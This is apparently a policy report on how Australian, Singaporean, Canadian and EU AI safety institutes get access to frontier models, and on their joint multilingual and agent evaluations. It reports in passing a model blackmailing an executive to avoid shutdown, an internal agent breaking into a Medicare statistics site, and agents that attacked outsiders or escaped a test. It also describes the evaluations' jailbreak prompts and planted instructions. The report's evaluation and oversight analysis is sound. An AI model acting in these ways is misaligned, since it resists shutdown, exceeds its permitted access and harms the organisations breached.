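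The government's best reply is that the memorandum excludes preferential treatment in procurement, grants and regulatory decisions. Australia also stayed free to deal with Anthropic's competitors and signed with Microsoft 22 days later, so it has less reason to worry about annoying any one supplier.

That reply addresses favouritism towards the company but not reluctance to criticise it. The institute isn't a regulator, so a decision to delay a test report or leave out a comparison wouldn't be a "regulatory decision". The promise of no preferential treatment is in a document that isn't meant to have legal effect, although Australia's ordinary rules on procurement and grants still apply.

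Charlton argued more broadly in his speech that safety and innovation support each other, because people won't use technology they don't trust. If so, a department that wants more people to use AI should also want credible tests. This is plausible over ten years, but it's less reassuring in the week before a chief executive's visit, because investment brings immediate benefits while those of trust take longer.

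The same speech shows how hard it is for outsiders to detect softness towards a company. Charlton described a simulation in which a model blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down in 96 per cent of trials, but he attributed the test only to "one of the major AI labs". Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young, in *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia*, pointed out that a company hoping to expand massively in Australia makes one of the models that have behaved in such ways. Charlton may have left out the lab's name to be tactful, or because it didn't matter to his point.

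Moving the institute to another department wouldn't remove the conflict, because the whole government wants the investment. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese met both chief executives himself. In July his own department gained an Office of AI to speed up new national standards, mostly for data centres, according to *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton). Computer Weekly quotes Albanese as saying that getting the standards right would "enhance our appeal to international investors".

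### Microsoft, OpenAI and Google

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026) has the same disclaimers as Anthropic's but more detail on safety. Microsoft "will engage in technical exchanges and collaborative research" with the institute, including on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities. It also intends to work with the institute to study emotional dependence on chatbots, particularly among young people. This is a sensible subject for a small institute because researchers can study it using products already on sale. The memorandum doesn't promise access to unreleased models either.

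Microsoft signed a second memorandum in June, with the home affairs minister. It covers cyber security and the resilience of critical infrastructure, according to IDM's *Canberra And Microsoft Align on Digital Resilience*.

The federal government does not appear to have a similar agreement with OpenAI or Google. OpenAI did sign a memorandum in December 2025, but with an Australian company, as part of a A$7 billion infrastructure deal. Ayres, Chalmers and Charlton welcomed the deal on the government's behalf in *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*, although there was no published agreement on how the government's institute would examine OpenAI's models.

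### Kate Chaney's criticism and the case for more money

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, welcomed the Anthropic memorandum but thought it fell short. In her statement on the day of the signing, Chaney (2026) called the institute chronically under-resourced, with less than a fifteenth of its British counterpart's annual funding. She argued that without more money it couldn't keep pace with AI or work credibly with foreign partners.

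She also complained that the memorandum was "largely concerned with existential risks", such as loss of control or biological weapons, and neglected harms such as scams and misinformation. She was right that it does little about everyday harms, but it does little about frontier risks either. The published text mentions neither loss of control nor biological weapons, and most of its clauses are about the economy.

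Chaney later included better funding for the institute among 18 priorities in a discussion paper. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* proposes up to A$100 million a year, about 13 times the institute's average annual budget. The article argues that Britain gets early access to models because of its larger budget, and that Australia had no chance to test Anthropic's Mythos.

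Money would help the institute to use access well. A developer has little reason to hand over an unreleased model to a team that can't test it properly, and a larger team could do more with open-weight models if the developer refused. But Britain missed Mythos 5.1 in September despite its large budget. The article argues for a stronger watchdog partly on economic grounds, presenting the spending as a way to attract a testing industry and capture more of the money in AI.

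Australia got access to Mythos Preview in June, in the same expansion as Japan. Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a summary of press coverage on her website, notes that the Australian Signals Directorate welcomed the news but the home affairs minister's office declined to give details. The institute may have worked with the model through the directorate. As in Japan, though, the access was meant for finding and fixing flaws in the country's own systems, and no Australian evaluation of Mythos appears to be public.

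### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent, whose task was to research medical spending, retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

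OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for the public to report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the message the next afternoon. The AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, when three months had passed since the break-in.

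That is the only part the institute is known to have played. The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, but public accounts don't describe the institute examining the agent, reading its transcripts or getting access to the model. Unless it received more in private, it had to rely on what OpenAI chose to disclose. Britain's institute, by contrast, had the full record when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a test in July, because it had run the test itself.

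An agreement like Anthropic's wouldn't have helped much, because it doesn't require the company to report incidents. Early access to finished models might not have helped either. OpenAI explained in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the breaches happened during internal training and evaluation, possibly before there was a product to show anyone. An outside tester would have needed to see some of what OpenAI's agents were doing inside the company.

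OpenAI apologised on 28 September for the breaches and for its handling of them. It named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). The taskforce may be useful, but it belongs to the company whose agent caused the breaches.

### A planned regulator

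In July, Charlton had defended leaving AI safety to existing regulators, with the institute as their adviser. On 10 November, Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to fine companies. According to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), it would enforce standards for every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia. These would include security controls throughout a model's development and rapid reports to the government when a model misbehaves. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

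Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that developers would also have to allow independent evaluations of their models. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the rules will require independent checks of frontier models. This would give Australia a legal basis for insisting on a test, which none of its memoranda provide.

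How much it helps will depend on the details of the law. If a developer can choose and pay its own evaluator, the institute may get no more access than it has now. If the law names the institute as an evaluator, the law will need to specify whether tests happen before release, how deep the access goes and who can publish the results. The institute will also need enough specialists to do the work. Its current budget falls from A$10.5 million in 2026–27 to A$7.8 million in 2027–28, just as the new duties might begin.

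## Singapore, Canada and the international network: testing shared between institutes

Small institutes can depend less on developers if they divide the testing among themselves. One institute can run the software while the others translate the questions and check the answers in their own languages, so no member needs a staff as large as the British institute's. The international network ran three joint exercises of this kind in 2024 and 2025, and Singapore's institute helped lead all of them.

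### Singapore's university base

In 2024, Singapore's government made an existing research group, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. The institute works closely with IMDA, the government agency for the digital economy.

A university can hire researchers on academic terms, which avoids some of the civil service pay limits that Japan's institute complains of. Academics also expect to publish their results. But public grants pay for the centre, so ministers can still influence it, and universities often want research money from the companies that an institute might have to criticise.

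### The language exercise

The network tried out joint testing in November 2024. Staff of the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when asked to answer from a given text. The model is open-weight, so the institutes didn't need Meta's permission to test it.

Singapore, Japan and Britain then led a much larger exercise on languages, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), gives the full results. All ten of the network's members except the United States took part. The table compares this exercise with a later one on agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry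 out tasks. The agent figures cover only the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

| | Language exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain | The same nine |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | One closed and one open-weight, both unnamed |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Test material | 699 prompts in English, over 6,000 translated | 156 tasks per language |
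| Average share of safe responses | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% (closed) and 23% (open-weight) |
| Disagreement between human and automated grading | Up to 18.9%, in Japanese | 15–36% for one grader, 23–41% for the other |

For the language exercise, the institutes started from English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. They translated the prompts using both people and software, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore's staff then ran the prompts on both models using Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit from Singapore. Another AI model graded every answer. People at the institutes then graded the answers in their own languages, and their grade stood if the two differed. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests themselves, to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

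The models' safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in the best other language, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

The automated grader disagreed with human graders on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, and Telugu, at 15 per cent. It usually arose when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained that the hair needed its root. The automated grader accepted this answer, but the human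 grader didn't.

Errors in automated grading matter more for small institutes, which need it to handle thousands of answers. The error rate of 18.9 per cent is larger than the 11-point gap between the two models' average scores, so an institute that relied on the software alone could rank the models in the wrong order.

Vij and colleagues named both models but did not reveal which one got which score. The institutes mainly wanted to improve their methods, which is a fair reason for playing down the scores. But a Singaporean hospital choosing between the two models would learn little from the results.

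It's also unclear exactly which models they ran. Vij and colleagues say both have 20 to 30 billion parameters, which fits Gemma 2, but the open-weight versions of Mistral Large have 123 billion.

### The agent exercise

In 2025 the institutes turned to testing agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a separate set on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singapore-led tests. Only three members of the network ran the hacking tests, including the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

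Singapore's tests gave each agent a task and a set of simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or website with a planted instruction, such as one to send someone's private data to a stranger. In the rest, the agent could do damage by being careless, for example when asked to post some tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

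Both models did much worse than the models in the language exercise. The closed model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the open-weight model between 14 and 35 per cent. The two exercises used different models and questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but Seah and colleagues think agents are probably harder to make safe.

The scores were low partly because agents that couldn't use their tools failed some of the harmless tasks, even when they did nothing dangerous. In English, agents failed about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A more skilful agent would avoid those failures but might also complete more of the malicious tasks, so it's hard to predict from these results how safe a better model would be.

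Some agents seemed to realise they were in a simulation. One followed instructions to create a fake identity and apply for a US social security number with it, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English. An agent that thinks its tools are fake may do things it would refuse to do with real ones, so simulated tools can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

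Automated grading was less reliable here than in the language exercise. The automated graders classified one task, moving money out of stolen accounts, as harmless. They were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin.

The sample was also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and each model did each task only once. These results are enough to conclude that the agents were often unsafe, but not to rank languages whose scores are close.

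The institutes needed no access agreement for the closed model if it was already on sale, but open-weight models gave them more freedom. South Korea compared six open-weight models, running each five times, and found that larger models usually passed more often than smaller ones. France ran a different model on its own machines with a revised grading prompt.

The exercise also let members use expertise from outside government. Australia drew on researchers at CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). That helps explain how Australia could take part before its institute existed.

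### What open-weight models show late or never

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks to attack. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to estimate the overall gap, not just in hacking, at four to eight months.

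In 2026 Anthropic replaced its Mythos 5 model after 84 days and the next version after 69. At that pace, a lag of four to seven months spans about one and a half to three releases. By the time an institute finds a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, the closed model that first had it may no longer be on sale.

Open-weight models may also take longer to catch up after a sudden advance. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had observed, and the institute cautions that its results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. If the usual lag held, open-weight models would have caught up between August and November.

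In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the British and American institutes tested it together. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but did significantly worse than the newest closed models, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. So three months after Mythos alarmed Japan's government, an institute that could test only open-weight models still couldn't have examined the abilities that caused the alarm.

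An institute that tested only open-weight models would never see a closed model's safeguards. Developers of closed models filter requests, monitor accounts and ban users, all on their own servers. Open-weight models can't have these protections once people run them on their own machines. They can still refuse requests, but when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks, UK AISI's staff asked again a few times. That doesn't show whether Anthropic's filters would have stopped the same requests.

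An institute can test some of those filters through an ordinary account once a model goes on sale. It can't do this with a product available only to vetted customers, such as Mythos 5. It also can't study agents that a developer uses only internally, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics site.

Open-weight models are much cheaper to test. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An institute could also develop its tests on open-weight models so that they are ready if a developer later gives it access to a closed model.

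### Canada's institute and OpenAI's safety protocols

Canada's institute mainly organises and funds research. A briefing by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes its two research programmes. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs one, in which academics propose their own subjects. CIFAR announced ten small projects in June 2025 and two larger ones that November, on AI-generated material in the courts and AI models' bias against dialects. The National Research Council runs the other, and has started at least 13 projects for the government on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of AI agents.

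Funding academics through research grants is a cheap way to get good researchers, and academics who propose their own subjects are harder for a minister or a company to steer. But a professor with a three-year grant can't easily set aside other work to test a new model in the week before its release. The institute needs its own staff for that, or an agreement with the research council to have people ready.

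The institute's leadership is close to the minister. Its executive director, Alexandra Dostal, is also the senior official for strategic policy at the industry department, which promotes Canadian AI companies.

In 2026 Canada's institute gained some access to OpenAI as a result of a shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. On 4 March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then announced that he would ask the institute to "examine OpenAI's model", as Ernst reported in *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*.

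By 10 April, Solomon was saying that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (Karadeglija, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). Four days later, he told senators that the institute was looking at the company's "systems" and would report to him so that the government could decide how to regulate (Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence*, transcript, 2026).

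Models, protocols and systems are different things. From the context, Solomon probably meant OpenAI's procedures for spotting dangerous users and deciding when to call the police. Those procedures matter a great deal after Tumbler Ridge, but studying them doesn't reveal what an unreleased model can do. Neither the government nor OpenAI appears to have published the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the institute read documents, questioned staff or tested anything. By early December the institute did not appear to have published its report either.

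Solomon got this access by threatening regulation. He had told OpenAI to protect children "or the hammer comes down". The threat worked at a moment of public anger, but it probably wouldn't secure routine access to every new model. The minister also chose the company and the subject, so the access gave the institute little more control over its own work.

Solomon also told the senators that he had met Anthropic's leaders that morning and that the institute was taking part in talks about Mythos. He would not give details.

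### What partners may pass on

Suppose Britain's institute has tested an unreleased Anthropic model and Canada's institute wants to know the results. Britain's institute can easily share its methods, many of which are already public. Inspect and Moonshot are free to download, as is the testing tool from Japan's institute. Sharing access is much harder, because Anthropic decides who may use the model. The American and British institutes have tested closed models together, but both had relationships with the developers.

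The most detailed public agreement on sharing confidential results is the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), which the two governments signed in March. It covers joint research, staff exchanges and the exchange of information about AI risks and evaluations, but it does not authorise either side to share security-classified information. Like Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, it isn't legally binding.

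Each government is to keep confidential what it receives from the other. Before disclosing any of it, a government should try to give the other reasonable notice, but it doesn't need permission. The two also coordinate before publishing general information about their joint work, which gives each a chance to ask for a delay. These terms wouldn't override a promise to a developer. If Anthropic showed Australia a test result on condition that Australia not share it, the memorandum wouldn't entitle Canada to see it.

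Australia's May 2026 agreement with Britain covers information about new AI capabilities and risks, advice on testing, and joint research, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The published overview does not mention access to models.

Britain and Canada agreed to tighter secrecy in October, two days after news broke that Britain had regained early access to American models. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announces that the two countries will improve how they share information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence for decades. They already have secure networks and staff with security clearances, so Britain could send Canada a classified warning that a new model can attack power grids.

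That leaves out Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Kenya, France and the EU. The network could split into an inner group that gets warnings and an outer group that gets only methods. The inner group would also include the American government, so British officials might be more careful about passing on what they learned from an American company.

Under the partnership, the British and Canadian governments have promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. A Canadian posted to London could learn to test a frontier model by helping with a real test, if the developer allowed it. They probably couldn't take the results home, but Canada would gain a skill that is hard to learn from documents. British and Canadian staff have worked together before, and in July 2025 their institutes agreed to a C$1 million partnership to fund AI alignment research.

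A coordinated evaluation could mean that both institutes test the same model in the same week and compare results. This would give outsiders more reason to trust the findings than a single test would. But Canada's institute could take part before a model's release only if the developer gave it access too.

### One test or ten

Developers have good reasons not to want a separate test for every country. If the network's ten members each tested a model for a week, one after another, the tests would take 70 days, a day longer than Anthropic took to replace Mythos 5.1. The institutes could test at the same time, but the developer's engineers would have to help ten teams at once. Four developers and ten institutes would also need 40 access agreements.

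Adding testers also raises the chance of a leak. If each of ten institutes had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret about a given model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 9.6 per cent.

The institutes might also disagree about what counts as safe. In the language exercise, one prompt about intellectual property involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers pointed out that the poem has been out of copyright there since 2016, because Eliot died in 1965 and Canadian copyright then lasted 50 years after the author's death. In Britain it lasts 70 years, so the poem stays in copyright until the end of 2035. A model that helped someone republish it would pass in Canada and fail in Britain. Countries probably agree much more about biological weapons.

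OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency and accountability, and asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release.

A shared test would answer most of these objections. The developer would deal with one team, which would run every member's questions and share the results with all of them. Under mutual recognition, members would accept each other's tests, so Australia would not repeat tests that Canada had already run. The October partnership between Britain and Canada includes work on compatible standards that would let them recognise good security practices, but it doesn't commit either country to accept the other's test results.

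Canada has proposed a more ambitious arrangement, an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. Solomon discussed it with other G7 ministers in September 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators. The Financial Stability Board can't legally bind its members, and it works largely because they have powers over banks at home. Most safety institutes have no such powers over developers.

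An international board would also need the US government's support, because the White House could ask American companies to withhold models from the board, as it reportedly did with Britain's institute.

Pooling would also make small members depend on whoever runs the tests. In the language exercise, Singapore chose the settings, ran the models, wrote the grading guide and analysed the results. Most other members saw only part of the process, so they could correct a bad grade in their own language but might not have noticed if Singapore had left out an awkward set of questions. The risk is greater with a closed model, because members couldn't rerun the test themselves. If the lead institute softened a finding to protect its access, every other member would unknowingly repeat the softer version.

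Institutes that rely on one lead institute for access to a model would also lose it together. If three institutes had separate agreements, each with a 10 per cent chance of losing access for unrelated reasons, all three would lose it in one case in a thousand. If they all relied on a lead institute with the same 10 per cent risk, all three would lose it in one case in ten. In practice, separate agreements would protect them less than in this example, because the causes are often related. A single order from Washington could shut out every foreign institute.

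Joint publication gives small institutes some protection from developers. A company that wanted to punish Singapore for a bad result would also have to confront the eight other governments that signed the report. But all nine would have to agree on the wording, and the most cautious one could insist on a milder version.

The network has already used some of the obvious remedies. Different members led different exercises, and Australia and Japan repeated part of Singapore's work. For tests of closed models, a lead institute could share the full transcripts with the others, if the developer agreed, so they could grade the answers themselves.

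### Specialising in local languages and uses

Some people think small institutes should leave general tests of frontier models to Britain and the United States and concentrate on local languages and uses. Only local experts can do some of this work well. A tester in London who can't read Telugu won't notice when a model's Telugu answer is nonsense. In the agent exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks based on scams such as phishing and impersonation. Canada's project on AI-generated evidence will probably be more useful to Canadian judges than another general hacking test.

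Developers seem to value this work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from an association of frontier developers, cites an exercise in which Singapore's IMDA brought together over 350 people from nine Asian countries, who got AI models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. A cynical explanation for developers' interest is that a report on stereotypes is unlikely to delay a launch.

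Languages also matter for the most serious dangers. If a model's safeguards against jailbreaks fail half the time in Korean, an attacker anywhere can use translation software to exploit that. The models in the language exercise were fairly old and current ones may do better, but someone has to test them to find out. In the agent exercise, English was safer than other languages for the closed model but not for the open-weight one, so developers can't assume that every model is weakest in the same languages.

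Testing models in its own language could help a small institute negotiate with companies. Japan's institute, for example, could check before an Anthropic release whether Japanese prompts get past the filters on biological weapons. Anthropic would have more to lose by shutting out an institute that did this well. The main difficulty would be finding staff who are fluent in the language and know which details about a pathogen are dangerous.

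Specialisation also leaves a gap, because an institute expert only in Kiswahili scams can't tell its government whether a new model could shut down the country's power grid. The government would have to trust the developer or another country's institute on that question, and it would have few staff who could judge whether that trust was justified.

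## The European Union and South Korea: access required by law

The European Union can order developers to open a model for testing and fine developers that refuse. South Korea's law requires developers of the largest models to manage risks and report to the government, but it doesn't expressly entitle the country's safety institute to examine those models. As of early December 2026, the EU did not appear to have used its power to test, and it got access to Anthropic's Mythos only after months of negotiation.

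### The powers in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied in stages since August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers have extra duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

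Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the documents that developers must keep, or anything else it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat. The Commission can then demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

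*Article 93* lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is one of the offences. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

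An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change Article 92. It also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most products that companies build on their own models, which adds to the office's work.

It's less clear whether the AI Office can insist on testing a model before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that it can, but Article 92 doesn't mention timing. Developers have to tell the Commission once they realise a model in development will fall into the most advanced group, so the office may learn of it early. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market, but only if the developer appears to have broken the law. Nothing in these articles obliges a developer to delay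 a launch while the office runs its tests.

### Access as deep as an employee's

The Act mentions interfaces and source code but gives little detail. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, adds much of the missing detail. The European Commission can ask for the weights, access to the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. It can ask for everything that the developer's own employees can see.

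The regulation also covers some ways a developer could spoil a test. The Commission can set a deadline and minimum speeds, so a company can't comply by providing an interface that answers only one question a minute. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, because a developer that can see the questions could prepare its next model for them.

On paper, the Commission's access is deeper than the access Britain's institute has described, which includes models' full reasoning and versions without cyber filters, but not model weights. But the Commission would need a secure place to work. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to find hidden risks, and that remote testing needs safeguards for both the evaluators and the developer's data.

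Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings, and the experts must keep developers' secrets. The AI Office could therefore learn more about a model than the British institute does but tell the public less.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Christoph notes that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information.

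A signatory to the Code should have independent outside evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, in addition to testing the model itself. The Code allows exceptions, for example if the model is no riskier than a similar one that has already passed an assessment, or if the company searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The paper also says that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. A developer could give an evaluator an ordinary interface for a few days and argue that this was appropriate.

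The developer also chooses the evaluator, so it can look for a lenient one. The AI Office has been consulting experts on how qualified and independent evaluators should be, and any standards that result could rule out the worst choices. But the Code doesn't entitle even a well-qualified national institute to be the evaluator.

### Five months to get Mythos

By May 2026 the Commission had been asking Anthropic for access to Mythos for weeks without success, while OpenAI was sharing its GPT-5.5-Cyber model with the AI Office, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers, it would make sure to receive access "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

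Anthropic then offered access to a different body, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join the company's programme for defending important software. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

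The American export ban of 12 June interrupted the talks. On 1 July, a day after the ban ended, the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public on 10 September, 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5 nine days earlier, and ENISA could use it only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. OpenAI had been quicker to provide access. ENISA already had its GPT-5.6-Cyber model and had also received GPT-6 Astra, then about a week old, as Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

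The AI Office had access to at least one restricted OpenAI model, but there is no public sign that it has received Mythos. RUSI writes that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. That would explain why Anthropic dealt with ENISA, which can't fine it under the AI Act. But ENISA is also a cybersecurity agency, which made it the natural partner for a programme about fixing software.

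The new legal powers may have helped secure access in the final weeks, since it came 39 days after they took effect. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission hasn't said whether pressure led to the agreement. Anthropic made its offer two months before the powers took effect, so only the threat of them could have influenced it.

The Commission would probably have had a good case if it had demanded the model in August. Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations, but the same model was on general sale as Fable 5, so Anthropic would have found it hard to argue that the underlying model wasn't on the European market.

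### Questions before tests

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes the AI Office's technical dialogues with developers as "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative".

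The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models hacked outside organisations. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

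If the formal answers are also insufficient, Article 92 would let the office test the models. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test, and a company could argue that the law covers only models it has put on the market. If that argument succeeds, the EU would have no right to examine the internal agents that caused some of the year's worst incidents, including the Medicare breach in Australia.

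Four months without a compulsory test does not prove that the power is useless. A regulator normally asks questions first, and developers may cooperate because they know what could follow. But Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, as saying that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". The six months end in early February 2027.

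### Contractors who do the testing

The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web. The Japanese institute's March count of about 60 may include people with other duties. Christoph cites the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts advises the office, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

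The office relies on contractors for much of the technical work. It put €9.08 million into a tender with six parts, five of them on specific dangers such as hacking, loss of control and manipulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. If all six contracts last three years, the tender comes to about €3 million a year, a small fraction of the British institute's budget.

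FAR.AI, an American non-profit, leads the three-year project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the tasks, which include writing scenarios and tests, attacking models' safeguards and briefing the Commission. The contractors therefore help decide what counts as dangerous, as well as measuring it. The other consortium members are SecureBio and SaferAI, and there are three subcontractors.

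SecureBio also has a contract with the US government's testing centre (SecureBio, 2026). This could help the EU, because SecureBio can bring experience from one job to the other. But if the EU and the US disagree about a model, both would be relying partly on the same specialists.

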